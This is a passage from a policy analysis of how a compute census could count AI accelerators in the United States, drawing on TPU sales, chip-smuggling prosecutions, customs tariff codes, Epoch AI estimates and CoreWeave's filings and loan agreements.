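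Broadcom helps Google design TPUs and supplies the finished chips, and its invoices list the type and quantity. Based on Broadcom's disclosures, Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 to $13 billion on TPU chips in 2025. Google can then send the chips to any of its data centers without a contract, and only its own inventory will show where they went. Much the same is true of Amazon's Trainium chips. Meta and Microsoft also have custom chips, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals because the two companies make far fewer.

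This makes a census easier in one respect, because the government could ask Google for a single inventory instead of piecing together the files of dozens of server makers and distributors. But the locations in that inventory would be hard to check. Broadcom's deliveries would reveal whether Google had left out half a million chips, but not whether it had listed a chip in the wrong state or country. By contrast, the seller of an Nvidia server usually has at least one address that it recorded independently of the owner.

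Sales of TPUs to other companies are changing this. In April 2026 Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google, but it said it would revisit that for later quarters because Broadcom planned to begin selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Such a sale creates an invoice with an outside buyer, and the chips belong in the buyer's total rather than Google's. If Anthropic only rents TPUs in a Google data center, Google remains the owner and its inventory is the record to ask for. The figure of nearly a fifth is therefore for the end of 2025, and any TPUs Broadcom has since delivered to outside buyers will have lowered it. An announced deal, like Oracle's order for Abilene, doesn't show that the chips were delivered.

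### Buyers who lied

Smuggling prosecutions are a useful test of sales records because investigators have compared what the buyer told the seller with where the chips went. The most useful case for domestic sales is Operation Gatekeeper, in which the seller believed it was selling to an American customer for use in the United States.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, bought GPUs from the server maker Lenovo through a Houston shell company, Hao Global. The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that his first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 H100 baseboards, enough for 480 GPUs, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that they were for an end user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The next month, a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore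 and then Hong Kong. Lenovo called the transaction "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork.

Lenovo's invoice was probably mostly accurate. Hsu wanted H100s and had to pay for them, so he had no reason to misstate the model or quantity, and Hao Global was the actual buyer. The stated end user was false. The delivery address was for a data center that didn't exist, but Lenovo didn't have to send a truck there because the carrier picked up the boards from Lenovo's own building.

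Hsu's second order was for 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, at $55.6 million. This time he declared an AI company in Thailand as the end user. He and Lenovo split the order into three transactions, and BIS agents stopped the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. The smugglers then switched to warehouses around New York, where, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, workers covered the barcodes and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". The false description of the goods as adapters appeared in the export papers, not in Lenovo's files.

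Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of GPUs. He had agreed to buy about 7,000 GPUs from Lenovo. Two other men charged in the case have pleaded not guilty.

A domestic invoice is even weaker evidence if the seller is part of the scheme. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges involving Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled a real estate deal. An electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied the GPUs, and its owner is one of the defendants. Prosecutors say the group exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which went through Malaysia and Thailand according to Fortune (2025). Officers stopped the export of another 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. The seller and the buyer could have kept matching records of those sales, so comparing them in a census would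 not have revealed a problem.

In the other large cases, the seller knew the servers were leaving the United States, so these cases are evidence about end-user declarations in general rather than domestic sales. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. He allegedly gave manufacturers false documents that listed customers in Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one transaction from the indictment, a purchase order of about $7.6 million for 27 H100 servers. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and apparently they did. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27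 had gone on to China.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest alleged scheme, in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from one server maker in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Executives of the buyer and insiders at the server maker allegedly produced records naming the buyer as the end user. The server maker is not a defendant, but The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that it is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026.

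Besides filing the paperwork, the server maker audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later did its own inspection. The conspirators allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for these visits, using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies. An inspector who compared the stickers with the sales file could have found that they all matched. Turning the machines on would have been a better test, since the dummies didn't work and a real data-center GPU can report its serial number electronically.

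### What exposed them

Only one of these cases clearly shows a seller's checks stopping a sale. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, claiming to represent a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips. He signed a certification that they were not going to China. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*, English asked the server maker to copy two associates into an email thread about its compliance review. The staff noticed that one associate's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip maker then couldn't verify the Thai end user. English had already paid more than $20 million, but the sale fell through. The Daily Signal, citing the complaint, reports that Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal law enforcement.

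English tried again in April 2024 with another Thai company, another signed certificate and an order for 500 servers, but that sale failed too. Border officers later took a phone from one of his associates at Newark airport. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the phone contained a group chat called "GPU Partnership" in which the men discussed shipping through Thailand to China.

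In other cases, the most damaging evidence came from outside the sales files. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Lui's company allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, which would be unusual payers if the customers were data centers buying servers for their own use. A tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse where the Gatekeeper group was storing GPUs. Surveillance cameras recorded the work with the hair dryer.

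The schemes that investigators have found are small compared with the whole market, though there may be others. The $2.5 billion of servers in the largest case equals less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue over the two fiscal years that roughly cover the purchases. If all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling to China had started out as false domestic sales, a count from US sales records would have overstated the US stock at the time by about 5 percent, or by 12 percent at the top of Epoch's range. The real error should be much smaller, because most of the smuggled chips seem to have gone through server makers or small cloud companies in Asia. Epoch assumes that none came from sales to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. If that is right, false end users are mostly a problem among small buyers, and a census could focus its checks on them.

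### The best file to start from

For Nvidia and AMD chips, the best starting list is the shipment file and build records of the company that did the final assembly, usually the server maker or integrator. Together, these should give the model, quantity, serial numbers, buyer and first delivery address. The January 2026 certification of domestic shipments gives only a national total. Nvidia's own sales file covers more of the market than any one server maker's, but too many of its addresses are factories. It would be more useful as a check, because comparing serial numbers would show which GPUs Nvidia has sold but no assembler has shipped, and those are either still in stock or missing.

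Support registrations may have better addresses than the shipment file, but they leave out owners who do their own repairs. They probably also leave out most smuggled machines, since Nvidia says it doesn't support or repair restricted products. A server with no support history could be in a hyperscaler's data center in Oregon or on its way to Shenzhen. I would use registrations to update addresses, but I wouldn't conclude anything from a missing one.

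The shipment file's main weakness is that it gives each server's address only as of the day of delivery. Rapid market growth makes this less of a problem, because about four-fifths of the computing capacity in the United States in mid-2026 had reached the market since January 2025, so most of the addresses would be less than eighteen months old. Owners also don't often move large liquid-cooled racks. But the file doesn't show whether a server is still running at its first address or its owner has sold it, leased it out, scrapped it or sent it abroad. Lenovo's entry for Hsu's first order would have listed a Houston buyer, a pickup in North Carolina and an American end user, and it would not have changed after the boards reached Hong Kong.

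## What customs records show

The Virginia server was a domestic sale on paper, but a factory in Taiwan built it, so someone had to clear it through US customs. Most AI chips sold inside the United States also have to clear customs. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation, estimates that the country fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, counting chips of every kind. The share is probably lower for AI accelerators, because the step that joins an accelerator's processor to its memory takes place mostly in Taiwan.

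Accelerators usually reach US ports as part of a finished server, a rack or a circuit board rather than as loose chips. Taiwanese chipmakers ship mainly to assembly companies, according to industry sources in a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

### What an import entry contains

For each shipment the importer files an entry with U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP). For the Virginia server, the main fields would look roughly like this:

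| Field | What it shows | What a census still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importer of record | The party legally answerable for the entry, such as the owner, the server maker, a distributor or a customs broker | The final owner |
| Tariff code | A computer processing unit | The chip model |
| Value | About $300,000 | The number or price of the GPUs inside |
| Quantity | 1 | The eight GPUs |
| Country of origin | Taiwan | The US site |
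| Consignee | The US buyer or first recipient | The data center where the server ends up |

Sometimes the importer is the final owner, as when a hyperscaler buys racks from a Taiwanese assembler and imports them itself. Customs and Border Protection can then add up everything that company has brought in. This could be especially useful for Google's TPUs, whose locations are otherwise hard to check. A customs entry shows that a machine entered the United States, but not which state it is in.

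In other cases the server maker's American subsidiary imports the racks and then sells them. CBP treats the US party that bought the goods from the overseas shipper as the consignee, so the subsidiary is listed as both importer and consignee, and the cloud company in Virginia doesn't appear in the record.

The quantity field is also misleading, because it counts items rather than chips. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four. If the rack crosses the border whole, the quantity is 1. If the trays arrive separately, it is 18. The same number of GPUs in eight-GPU servers would be recorded as 9.

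Dividing value by quantity recovers some of this information. At roughly $50,000 per GPU, a 72-GPU rack costs $3.6 million. The H100 servers in the Lui indictment cost about $280,000 each, and an office desktop might cost $1,000. An official who could see individual entries could therefore pick out most AI hardware by price and make a fair guess at the number of GPUs per item. The guess would sometimes be wrong, because some expensive servers contain no accelerators. The commercial invoice should show what the item is, since customs rules require it to describe the goods in detail. But importers usually send CBP the invoice only when CBP asks.

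### The tariff codes

The US tariff schedule has no code of its own for AI accelerators. Three subheadings cover most of the hardware:

- **8471.50** covers processing units, with or without one or two storage, input or output units in the same housing. It leaves out computers that combine processing, input and output in one housing, and those that arrive as complete systems. Most servers belong here, and so do many desktop computers.
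- **8471.80** covers "other units of automatic data processing machines", as reproduced in Tandom's *8471.80—Other units of automatic data processing machines*.
- **8473.30** covers parts and accessories of those machines. The count is again by item, according to TariffLens' *8473.30.20.00* (2026), which describes one of its subdivisions.

A GPU on a circuit board can count as a computer part. CounselStack's *Slip Op. 26-4* reproduces a ruling by the US Court of International Trade on boards for mining cryptocurrency, each with a GPU and eight gigabytes of memory. The court agreed that the boards belonged under tariff code 8473.30.1180, according to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An Nvidia baseboard with eight H200s would plausibly fall under the same code, which also covers motherboards and many other circuit boards.

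Individual entries are rarely public, but the ruling also describes four that the importer filed in October and November 2021. All four "auto liquidated" on August 12, 2022, which means CBP's system automatically made the duty final at the classification the importer had declared. An accepted entry is therefore weak evidence that anyone inspected the goods.

### The January 2026 tariff

Since January 15, 2026, importers using any of these three codes have also had to declare whether their goods contain certain advanced chips. The proclamation put a 25 percent duty on those chips and on products containing them. The law firm Pillsbury treats the proclamation as part of the same policy as the BIS rule on H200 exports to China.

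The duty applies only to a chip that falls inside one of two narrow bands. In the first, the TPP is between 14,000 and 17,500 and the memory bandwidth is between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. In the second, the TPP is between 20,800 and 21,100 and the bandwidth is between 5,800 and 6,200. The proclamation writes the formula as:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. TPP doubles it because each step counts as two operations. An H200 can do about 990 trillion of these steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. That TPP and the chip's memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second are both inside the first band.

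A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, can do about 2,250 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 2,250 × 8 = 36,000, far above both bands.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No, the bandwidth is too low |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both figures are too high |

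Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) gives the same two chips, the H200 and the MI325X, as examples of what the duty covers. The limits apply to each chip separately, so a server with eight H200s is still within the band even though its combined TPP is over 126,000.

### What the declaration codes reveal

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) specifies which extra code importers should put on each entry. Importers use 9903.79.01 for covered chips on which they pay the duty. Codes 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09 are for covered chips that are exempt because of their use in the United States: large data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector.

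Code 9903.79.03 exempts chips "for use in U.S. data centers", but the proclamation defines a US data center as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. A census based on this code would therefore miss chips imported for smaller facilities. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H200, including cooling, 100 megawatts is enough for roughly 70,000 H200s. If the Virginia server is going to a smaller building, its importer has to find another exemption or pay about $75,000 in duty. The customs broker Joffroy's *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* explains that two identical chips from the same supplier can be subject to different duties depending on the use the importer declares.

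The exemptions also overlap. A "startup" is an emerging growth company under securities law, which can have more than a billion dollars in annual revenue, so a GPU cloud might qualify for both the startup and the data-center codes. Research and development is defined to include any systematic study directed toward greater knowledge, and an AI developer could argue that a training cluster fits that definition. The total under 9903.79.03 would therefore leave out some covered chips that went to data centers. The total under 9903.79.04, for repairs, would overstate additions to the stock of chips, since many of those chips replace failed ones.

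Even a completely accurate declaration under 9903.79.03 shows only that a chip is meant for a large AI site in the United States. The code does not include the site's name or address.

Customs records show even less about Blackwell chips. An importer enters a rack of B200s under 9903.79.02, the code for goods that fall under one of the three subheadings but outside the technical limits. The importer owes no extra duty and declares no end use. The same code covers H100s and ordinary office servers. Because Blackwell and later chips make up most new computing capacity, the end-use codes omit most of what a census would count.

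Press coverage sometimes overstates the effect of the data-center exemption. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of "computer processing units" entered the country almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026, and attributes this to the exemption. Most of that hardware was probably outside the duty's technical limits, so importers would have owed nothing on it even without the exemption. The $143.2 billion does not measure what importers declared under 9903.79.03.

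H200s that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China don't seem to fit any of the exemptions, so they should appear under 9903.79.01, the code for imports on which the duty was paid. CBP could look there first for chips to subtract from the domestic total, although some chips under that code will have stayed in smaller American data centers.

### How importers prove end use

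White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that importers can choose whether to claim one of these exemptions, which depend on the product's intended use. CBP's filing guidance specifies which code to use but not what evidence an importer needs. The proclamation lets the Commerce Secretary decide, after consulting CBP and the US International Trade Commission, whether end-use certifications are necessary, and any changes must appear in the Federal Register. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expected importers to need certifications and supporting documents, but no such requirement seems to have followed.

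General customs law still requires importers to take reasonable care that their declarations are correct and to keep supporting records for five years. A careful importer would probably keep a purchase order and a letter from the data center, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection could ask to see them.

Older, stricter customs rules for goods that get a lower duty because of their use require a declaration at entry and, within three years, a certificate from the end user or someone else who knows how the goods were used. If CBP applied that procedure to 9903.79.03, it would collect something close to a census entry for each covered shipment, but nothing for Blackwell chips.

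Without such a check, the duty gives importers a reason to claim an exemption even when they don't qualify. Someone who planned to smuggle H200s to China could declare that they were for a US data center and avoid the 25 percent duty. Hsu gave Lenovo the same false end use, but an importer who gives it to the government also risks customs penalties.

### Whether the tariff changed later in 2026

The duty, its technical limits and its declaration codes appear to have stayed the same through late November 2026. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2026) loaded the codes into its filing system in January. The US International Trade Commission (USITC), which publishes the tariff schedule, lists the legal source of each revision. The chip tariff doesn't appear in the lists for USITC's *2026 HTS Revision 8* (2026), from May, or *2026 HTS Revision 14* (2026), from July 31.

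Several signs suggested that a change might come. The January plan included a second phase of broader tariffs after trade negotiations, and JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* gives April 14 as the deadline for reporting on those talks. The Commerce Secretary also had to update the president on the data-center chip market by July 1. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) found that this update was still unpublished in late August. The proclamation doesn't require publication, so the secretary may have delivered it on time.

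That same month, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report that the data-center exemption might end. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay no tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). In late November, Taiwan's cabinet said Washington had still not announced broader chip tariffs, 聯合新聞網 reports.

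The separate tariffs that the administration proposed that month exempt servers and chips. The deadline for the final decision is March 11, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

If the administration removed the exemption, importers would have less reason to declare an end use, and CBP would lose the little information it now gets. Extending the duty to Blackwell while keeping the exemption would help a census much more, because importers would have to declare a use for the newest chips.

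### Entry data, trade totals and shipping manifests

Outsiders can't see individual import entries because CBP generally treats them as confidential, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' business information without legal authority. A government running a halt census could presumably get access through an arrangement between agencies, but a research group could not.

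The Census Bureau publishes monthly totals by tariff code, country, customs district and means of transport. These include air and truck cargo, so their coverage is good, but they don't include company names. The usual tables also don't show how much entered under 9903.79.03, because they group goods under the ordinary tariff codes, where CBP tells importers to report the value.

The government could improve these totals fairly easily. A federal committee can add statistical subdivisions to the tariff schedule without changing any duty, and USITC's *2026 HTS Revision 11* (2026), from July 1, consists entirely of that committee's changes. A separate line for servers with AI accelerators that also recorded the number of accelerators would give a national total every month.

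The Tariff Act requires U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to make parts of ship manifests public, including the names of the shipper and consignee, a general description of the cargo, and its weight. Data companies buy these records and sell searchable versions. But an importer can ask CBP to keep its name confidential for two years at a time, and the cargo description may be as vague as "computer equipment".

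Public manifests also leave out most of the relevant trade. CBP doesn't publish manifests for trucks or aircraft, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 against data companies that had sued for the aircraft records. AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air, and those from Mexico usually come by road. So finding no GPUs listed for a company in public manifests is almost no evidence that it imported none.

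### Turning an import value into a number of chips

Hsiao's $143.2 billion can be turned into a rough chip count:

**Accelerators = import value × AI share of that value ÷ value per accelerator**

Hsiao doesn't name a tariff code for the total, though the description suggests 8471.50. There is no public figure for the AI share of that total, so the estimates below assume 60 to 90 percent. The value per accelerator includes its share of the server or rack. Epoch AI's figure of a little under $50,000 per accelerator in a GB200 rack is a reasonable middle value. The low price allows for cheaper chips and for companies that declare low values on sales to their own subsidiaries, and the high price allows for newer racks. All three rows use 2.5 H100e per accelerator, which is about right for a GB200.

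| Estimate | AI share | Value per accelerator | Accelerators, million | H100e, million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | $60,000 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Middle | 75% | $50,000 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| High | 90% | $35,000 | 3.7 | 9.2 |

The high estimate is about 2.6 times the low one, and the true uncertainty is greater because the mix of chips is also unknown. If a quarter of the accelerators in the middle row were H100-class chips, the total would fall from 5.4 million to about 4.6 million H100e.

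Epoch AI's sales and import shares gave a US total of 8.6 million H100e for the same six months, within this range but well above the middle. At the middle row's price of $20,000 per H100e, that total would cost $172 billion, more than the whole published import value. Some of the difference may be circuit boards that entered under 8473.30. Google's TPUs probably also cost less for the same computing power, and some chips that vendors had sold were still at factories abroad. Import values alone are therefore precise enough to reveal an error like Voronoi's figure of 39.6 million H100e for 2025, but not to show whether half a million H100e are missing.

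### Assembly in Mexico and production in the United States

Mexico complicates the count because Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and other companies build many AI servers for American customers there. If GPU boards go straight from Taiwan to a Mexican factory, the first US record is the customs entry for the finished server when it crosses the border by truck. The entry may list Mexico as the origin, so a search for imports from Taiwan would miss it.

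The boards may also travel through the United States. They don't count as imports if they cross Texas under customs bond, but if an importer formally enters them there and later sends them to Mexico, they appear in the trade totals under 8473.30 on arrival and again under 8471.50 when they return inside a server. Adding the three codes to get a total for AI hardware would count those GPUs twice. Subtracting exports of boards to Mexico would fix part of this, as long as the export data separate GPU boards from everything else under the code.

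Customs records show less about servers assembled inside the United States. Nvidia announced in 2025 that two Taiwanese manufacturers would build AI supercomputers in Texas, Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth. If a server were assembled in Houston and shipped to Virginia, the import entry would be for its GPU boards and would list the factory as the consignee. CBP would have no record of the finished server or its shipment, so tracing it would have to start with the assembler's shipment file. Companies can also store and assemble foreign goods in foreign trade zones before formally importing them. A board can therefore be in Texas for months before it appears in the totals for goods entering US commerce, although the Census Bureau's broader import series counts it on arrival.

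AI chips with processors made in the United States can still appear in US import records. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, began producing Blackwell wafers in Arizona in 2025, but at first those wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that adds the memory. The packaged chips then came back through customs like any other accelerator. 聯合新聞網 lists other recent investments: a 12-nanometer process that Taiwan's UMC is developing with Intel, a chip-testing service in California and a wafer plant in Texas. None of these produces finished AI accelerators, so they don't affect the import records either.

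An accelerator has no import record only when fabrication, packaging and server assembly all happen in the United States. Lutnick's plan would reward companies for moving in that direction. Even then, the memory would probably come from abroad for some years, mostly from South Korea. A B200 uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a million imported stacks would be enough for at most 125,000 B200s.

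## What company accounts and loan filings show

CBP has no reason to follow the Virginia server after it clears customs, but the owner keeps the server on its books until selling or scrapping it. A company listed on a US stock exchange files a summary of its books with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter and a longer, audited one every year. Anyone can read these reports.

### One server in an annual report

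Suppose the server cost $300,000 and the company expects to use it for six years. In the year of purchase, the $300,000 counts as capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lived assets. The company records the server under property and equipment on its balance sheet and writes off $50,000 a year as depreciation. After three years the server's book value is $150,000, although it still has eight GPUs. After six years its book value is zero, though it may still be running.

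A hyperscaler's annual report doesn't list individual servers. The company typically reports all its servers on one line, often together with network equipment. Servers it hasn't started using may be on a different line with unfinished buildings.

| Disclosure | Use for a census | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | How fast an owner is adding equipment | Includes land, buildings and power equipment |
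| Property and equipment | Original cost of machines still on the books | No chip types or numbers |
| Depreciation | Rough age of the equipment | Follows a schedule, whether or not the machines still run |
| Leases | Equipment the company uses but doesn't own | Often mixes machines with buildings |
| Purchase commitments | Future deliveries | May include electricity, software and other goods |
| Major customers | Who rents from a GPU cloud | Companies can leave out the names |

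Leases can also cause double counting. Meta rents computing from CoreWeave and Google, according to Epoch AI. If Meta reported a lease on some of CoreWeave's machines, an analyst who added Meta's leased equipment to CoreWeave's property would count those machines twice.

### How Epoch AI turns revenue into chips

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's accounts to estimate how many chips it sold. Nvidia reports its data-center revenue every quarter and splits it into computing and networking. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of the computing revenue comes from hardware. It splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price.

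Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch puts the price of a GPU in a GB200 system at $33,000 to $42,000. At those prices, the revenue would buy between 262,000 and 333,000 GPUs, so the high count is 27 percent above the low one even though the revenue is known.

Epoch's model puts Nvidia's shipments through October 2025 at 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, about 15 percent below Nvidia's own figure, and 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, slightly above Nvidia's 4 million. Prices may partly explain the differences. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the 4 million Hoppers brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch's reading of the accounts gives about $126 billion. Rounding could explain much of the revenue gap, and some of the revenue was for server parts other than GPUs.

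### Dividing the chips among buyers

The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia attributes about half of its data-center revenue to its largest customers, but it sometimes calls them "large cloud service providers" and sometimes "hyperscalers." Epoch AI takes "hyperscalers" to mean five companies, including Meta, and "large cloud service providers" to mean the same group without Meta. A figure of 50 percent can therefore include Meta in one quarter and exclude it in another.

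Epoch starts with estimates from financial analysts and the research firm Omdia to divide that half among companies. For 2025, it assigns Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, Meta about 13 percent, Amazon and Google about 9 percent each, and Oracle 7 to 8 percent.

Epoch then compares these shares with each company's capital spending. Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $194 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2026. A 13 percent share means Meta spent about $25 billion on Nvidia equipment, or 35 percent of its $72 billion in capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11 percent in 2024. Epoch raised it because an unchanged share would imply that Nvidia's part of Meta's spending fell in 2025, when Meta was building heavily for AI.

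That adjustment is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. When Epoch instead based its estimate on capital spending alone, it got 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft. Epoch considers both results consistent with the analysts' figures, so this check can't settle a difference of two or three percentage points.

A share of revenue is also not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. If *h* is their share of the market and *d* is their discount, Epoch multiplies their chip counts by:

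**(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)**

With half the market and a 10 percent discount, this is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. A 5 percent discount gives about 1.03.

Finally, Epoch repeats the calculation thousands of times with randomly chosen prices, sales and shares, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The published estimate is the median, and the range around it contains 90 percent of the results. The ranges for different owners are not independent, because if Epoch has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably overestimated how many chips every large buyer has too.

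### The effect of a two-point error

If Epoch's estimate of one buyer's share is off by two percentage points, the error is 2% of $194 billion, or $3.9 billion. About $3.3 billion of that is for computing hardware, and the rest is for networking. At $40,000 per Blackwell GPU, $3.3 billion buys about 82,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s.

Epoch's figures for Oracle lead to nearly the same estimate. In these figures, a share of 7 to 8 percent corresponds to just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. With an allowance for a larger fourth quarter, each percentage point corresponds to about 100,000 H100e over the year.

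| Buyer | Estimated share, 2025 | Nvidia chips bought, million H100e | Effect of a two-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 2.1 | 10% |
| Meta | 13% | 1.3 | 15% |
| Amazon | 9% | 0.9 | 22% |
| Google | 9% | 0.9 | 22% |

In September 2025 the Stargate site in Abilene had about 250,000 H100 equivalents, so a two-point error is nearly as large as the whole site. The error doesn't change the world total, because chips missing from one buyer's estimate are counted in another's. But a government using the estimates could look for 80,000 GPUs at Meta when Amazon has them.

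The true error could well exceed two points for Amazon and Google, whose spending is harder to interpret. Amazon has the highest capital spending of the hyperscalers, but a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. It also builds data centers around its own Trainium chips. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta. Its TPU program probably cost more than that difference, so Google may have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, but the accounts don't show how much less.

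Bloomberg's analysts have also revised their estimates for Google and Amazon. In August 2024 they attributed 7 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Google and 6 percent to Amazon, but by January 2025 they attributed 5.6 percent to Google and 7.5 percent to Amazon. Epoch mostly rules out a 2025 share of 5 percent or less for either company and considers 15 percent unlikely. The difference between 5 and 15 percent is about a million H100 equivalents per company.

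Even an accurate total for TPU spending leaves the chips' computing capacity uncertain. When Epoch AI revised its TPU model, its estimates rose by less than 3 percent for cost, about 5 percent for the number of chips, and 36 percent for computing capacity. The main change was that Google seemed to have moved to more advanced TPUs sooner than Epoch had assumed.

### CoreWeave's GPU counts and power

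CoreWeave's accounts are easier to use because renting out AI chips is almost its whole business. The company disclosed 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public (Fortune, 2025). Hyperscalers publish much less. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of that year, but it never confirmed reaching that goal.

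Since going public, CoreWeave has regularly reported power rather than GPUs:

| Date | GPUs | Power | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | – |
| End of 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 32 |
| End of 2025 | – | More than 850 MW | 43 |
| September 2026 | – | More than 1,700 MW | – |

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives the site count for 2025, and the third-quarter results that CoreWeave (2026) released in November give the latest power figure. The latest GPU count it has disclosed seems to be 250,000, at the end of 2024.

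Power capacity can still give a fair estimate of how many GPUs a company runs. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU, including the rest of the server and the network. Blackwell GPUs need more, about 2,080 to 2,260 watts each. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs running at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion during the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

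The same method gives an estimate for September 2026. If CoreWeave filled the additional 850 megawatts with B300s at 2,260 watts each, it gained about 376,000 GPUs and had roughly 870,000 in total. The total would be lower if many of the new machines were Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, which use more power per GPU, or if CoreWeave's power figures include cooling, which Epoch assumes they exclude.

A count of chips in the United States would have to exclude those at CoreWeave's foreign sites. More than 1.3 of the 4.6 gigawatts that CoreWeave has under contract are abroad, but much of that isn't in use yet, so the foreign share of its contracted power is a poor guide to where its GPUs are now.

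### Loans secured by GPUs

Lenders need more detail than shareholders do, because they may have to seize the machines. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with H100s as collateral, which Reuters described as unusual in *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips*. The company now borrows this way routinely, and in 2026 it arranged facilities of $8.5 billion in March, $3.1 billion in May and $2.6 billion in August. If CoreWeave borrowed all $14.2 billion and spent it on servers at $50,000 per GPU, it could buy about 284,000 GPUs.

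CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the public contract for the May loan, names the borrower as CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, a subsidiary set up for this purpose. Within 60 days of each borrowing, the subsidiary must give the lenders the serial numbers of the racks it bought with the money. If it receives a document listing every GPU's serial number, it must make reasonable efforts to pass the document to the bank that administers the loan.

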